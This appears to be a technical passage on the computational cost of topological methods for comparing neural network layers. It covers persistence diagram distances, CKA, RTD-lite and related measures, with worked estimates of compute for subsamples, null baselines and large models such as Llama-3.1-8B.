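When the diagrams come from neuron graphs, matching them can take more computation than any other stage. Pérez-Fernández and colleagues gave up on the Wasserstein distance because of diagrams with a million bars. Matching two diagrams of that size with the Hungarian algorithm would take about $8 \times 10^{18}$ steps, or 250 years at a billion steps per second. A table of all possible moves between the two diagrams would take 4 TB of storage.

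Their experiments covered 475 trained networks and took about three days on a machine with two V100 GPUs and 1.5 TB of memory, an average of about nine minutes per network, including training. The networks were tiny by current standards. Those in the control experiment had about 690,000 parameters. Llama-3.1-8B has more than 11,000 times as many and would produce billions of bars.

The researchers had faster options than they assumed. If the geometric auction's running time keeps growing as $N^{1.6}$, the auction takes about 1,600 times as long for a million bars as for 10,000, whereas the Hungarian algorithm takes a million times as long. The sliced distance with six directions needs about 500 million comparisons, which takes seconds to minutes. Because every component bar in their diagrams starts at 0 and every loop bar ends at 1, sorting the bars would have taken about a second and given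 an upper limit on the Wasserstein distance between two networks of the same size that is often the exact value.

Songdechakraiwut and Wu leave the triangles in their correlation graphs unfilled so that sorting gives the exact distance between two networks of the same size. Comparing two graphs with thousands of neurons and millions of edges took about one second on a laptop. But the correlations must be computed first, and the work required grows with the square of the number of neurons.

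### Paired measures on the same inputs

With 1,000 inputs, CKA takes about as much computation as an $H_0$ distance. For layers with 768 and 4,096 neurons, computing the inner products between inputs takes about 2.4 billion multiplications, roughly as many as computing the two tables of distances.

CKA has an advantage with more inputs because one can also calculate it from the covariances between neurons, in time proportional to $n$ rather than $n^2$. At 30,000 inputs and the same widths, this method needs about a sixth of the multiplications and avoids tables with 900 million entries. Spanning trees generally have no such alternative, since any pair of inputs might be an edge.

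The paired measures based on spanning trees take time proportional to $n^2(\alpha(n)+d)$, where $\alpha(n)$ grows so slowly that it stays below 5 in practice. Wang and Hu timed them on 5,000 to 30,000 images. NTS-E was the fastest, followed by SRTD-lite and then RTD-lite, which needs three trees. NTS-E also keeps two full tables of 32-bit numbers in memory instead of three, which takes 7.2 GB instead of 10.8 GB at 30,000 inputs.

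The full RTD is much slower because it includes loops and works with two copies of every input. For 1,000 inputs, its table covers 2,001 points, which can form 1.3 billion triangles. Wang and Hu report that their layer-by-layer comparison of small networks would have taken several days with 1,000 images, so they used 500. When they trained an autoencoder to keep the topology of its input, the full RTD took 7,209 seconds and RTD-lite took 1,498.

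Diagram distances save computation when many models are compared. Each layer needs only one diagram, however many others it is compared with, while RTD-lite needs a new tree for every pair. GPT-2 small has 12 layers and Llama-3.1-8B has 32, so comparing every layer of one with every layer of the other takes 44 diagrams and 384 matchings. CKA can also reuse its inner products, so diagram distances have this advantage only over other topological measures.

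### Subsamples, null scores and seeds

A single score takes little compute, but it means little without error bars and a baseline. Suppose an experimenter trains ten networks of each of two architectures, with eight layers per network. The 20 networks form 190 pairs, of which 90 have the same architecture and provide a baseline for the variation between seeds. Comparing every layer of one network with every layer of the other, for all pairs, takes 12,160 comparisons. With 100 subsamples of the inputs, the experiment needs 16,000 diagrams and about 1.2 million matchings.

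Computing the $H_1$ diagrams would take about four and a half hours at one second each. The matchings would take another 34 hours if each took a tenth of a second. For $H_0$, comparing the sorted lists would take seconds or minutes in total. Subsampling doesn't require running the models again, because the distances for a subsample are already in the full table.

A null score takes more computation for diagrams than for paired measures. With CKA and RTD-lite, one can shuffle the inputs and reuse all the inner products or distances. The null score for a diagram requires shuffling each neuron's activations separately, which changes all the distances, so they must be recomputed for every shuffle. For a layer with 4,096 neurons, 200 shuffles require about 400 billion subtractions, which is still manageable on a GPU.

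For large language models, a proper seed baseline takes a lot of computation whichever diagram distance is used, because training models from additional seeds takes far more computation than the topology. Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 15 trillion tokens, and training takes about three times as much computation per token as running the model. Training a second copy from another seed would therefore take about 450 million times as much computation as collecting activations for 1,000 prompts of 100 tokens.

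### What the cheap version leaves out

An $H_0$ diagram keeps 999 of the 499,500 distances between 1,000 inputs. These are the distances at which clusters merge, and they contain no information about how the clusters are arranged.

For example, one layer might place 1,000 inputs along a straight line, one unit apart, while another places them around a circle with the same spacing. Both $H_0$ diagrams contain the bar (0, 1) 999 times, so the distance between them is 0. But the circle has a loop that lasts from threshold 1 to about 276, which makes the bottleneck distance for $H_1$ more than 137.

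Wang and Hu accept this loss for speed. Songdechakraiwut and Wu include loops but argue that higher-dimensional features are too rare and too hard to interpret to be worth computing. Stopping at $H_1$ seems reasonable for activation clouds too, since computing $H_2$ for 1,000 inputs takes about 250 times as many simplices.

Computing time alone is a weak reason to leave out $H_1$ when comparing a few models. If 1,000 inputs take too long, an experimenter can use smaller subsamples, although weak loops may then disappear. Ten subsamples of 250 inputs have about 26 million possible triangles in total, less than a sixth of the number for all 1,000 inputs.
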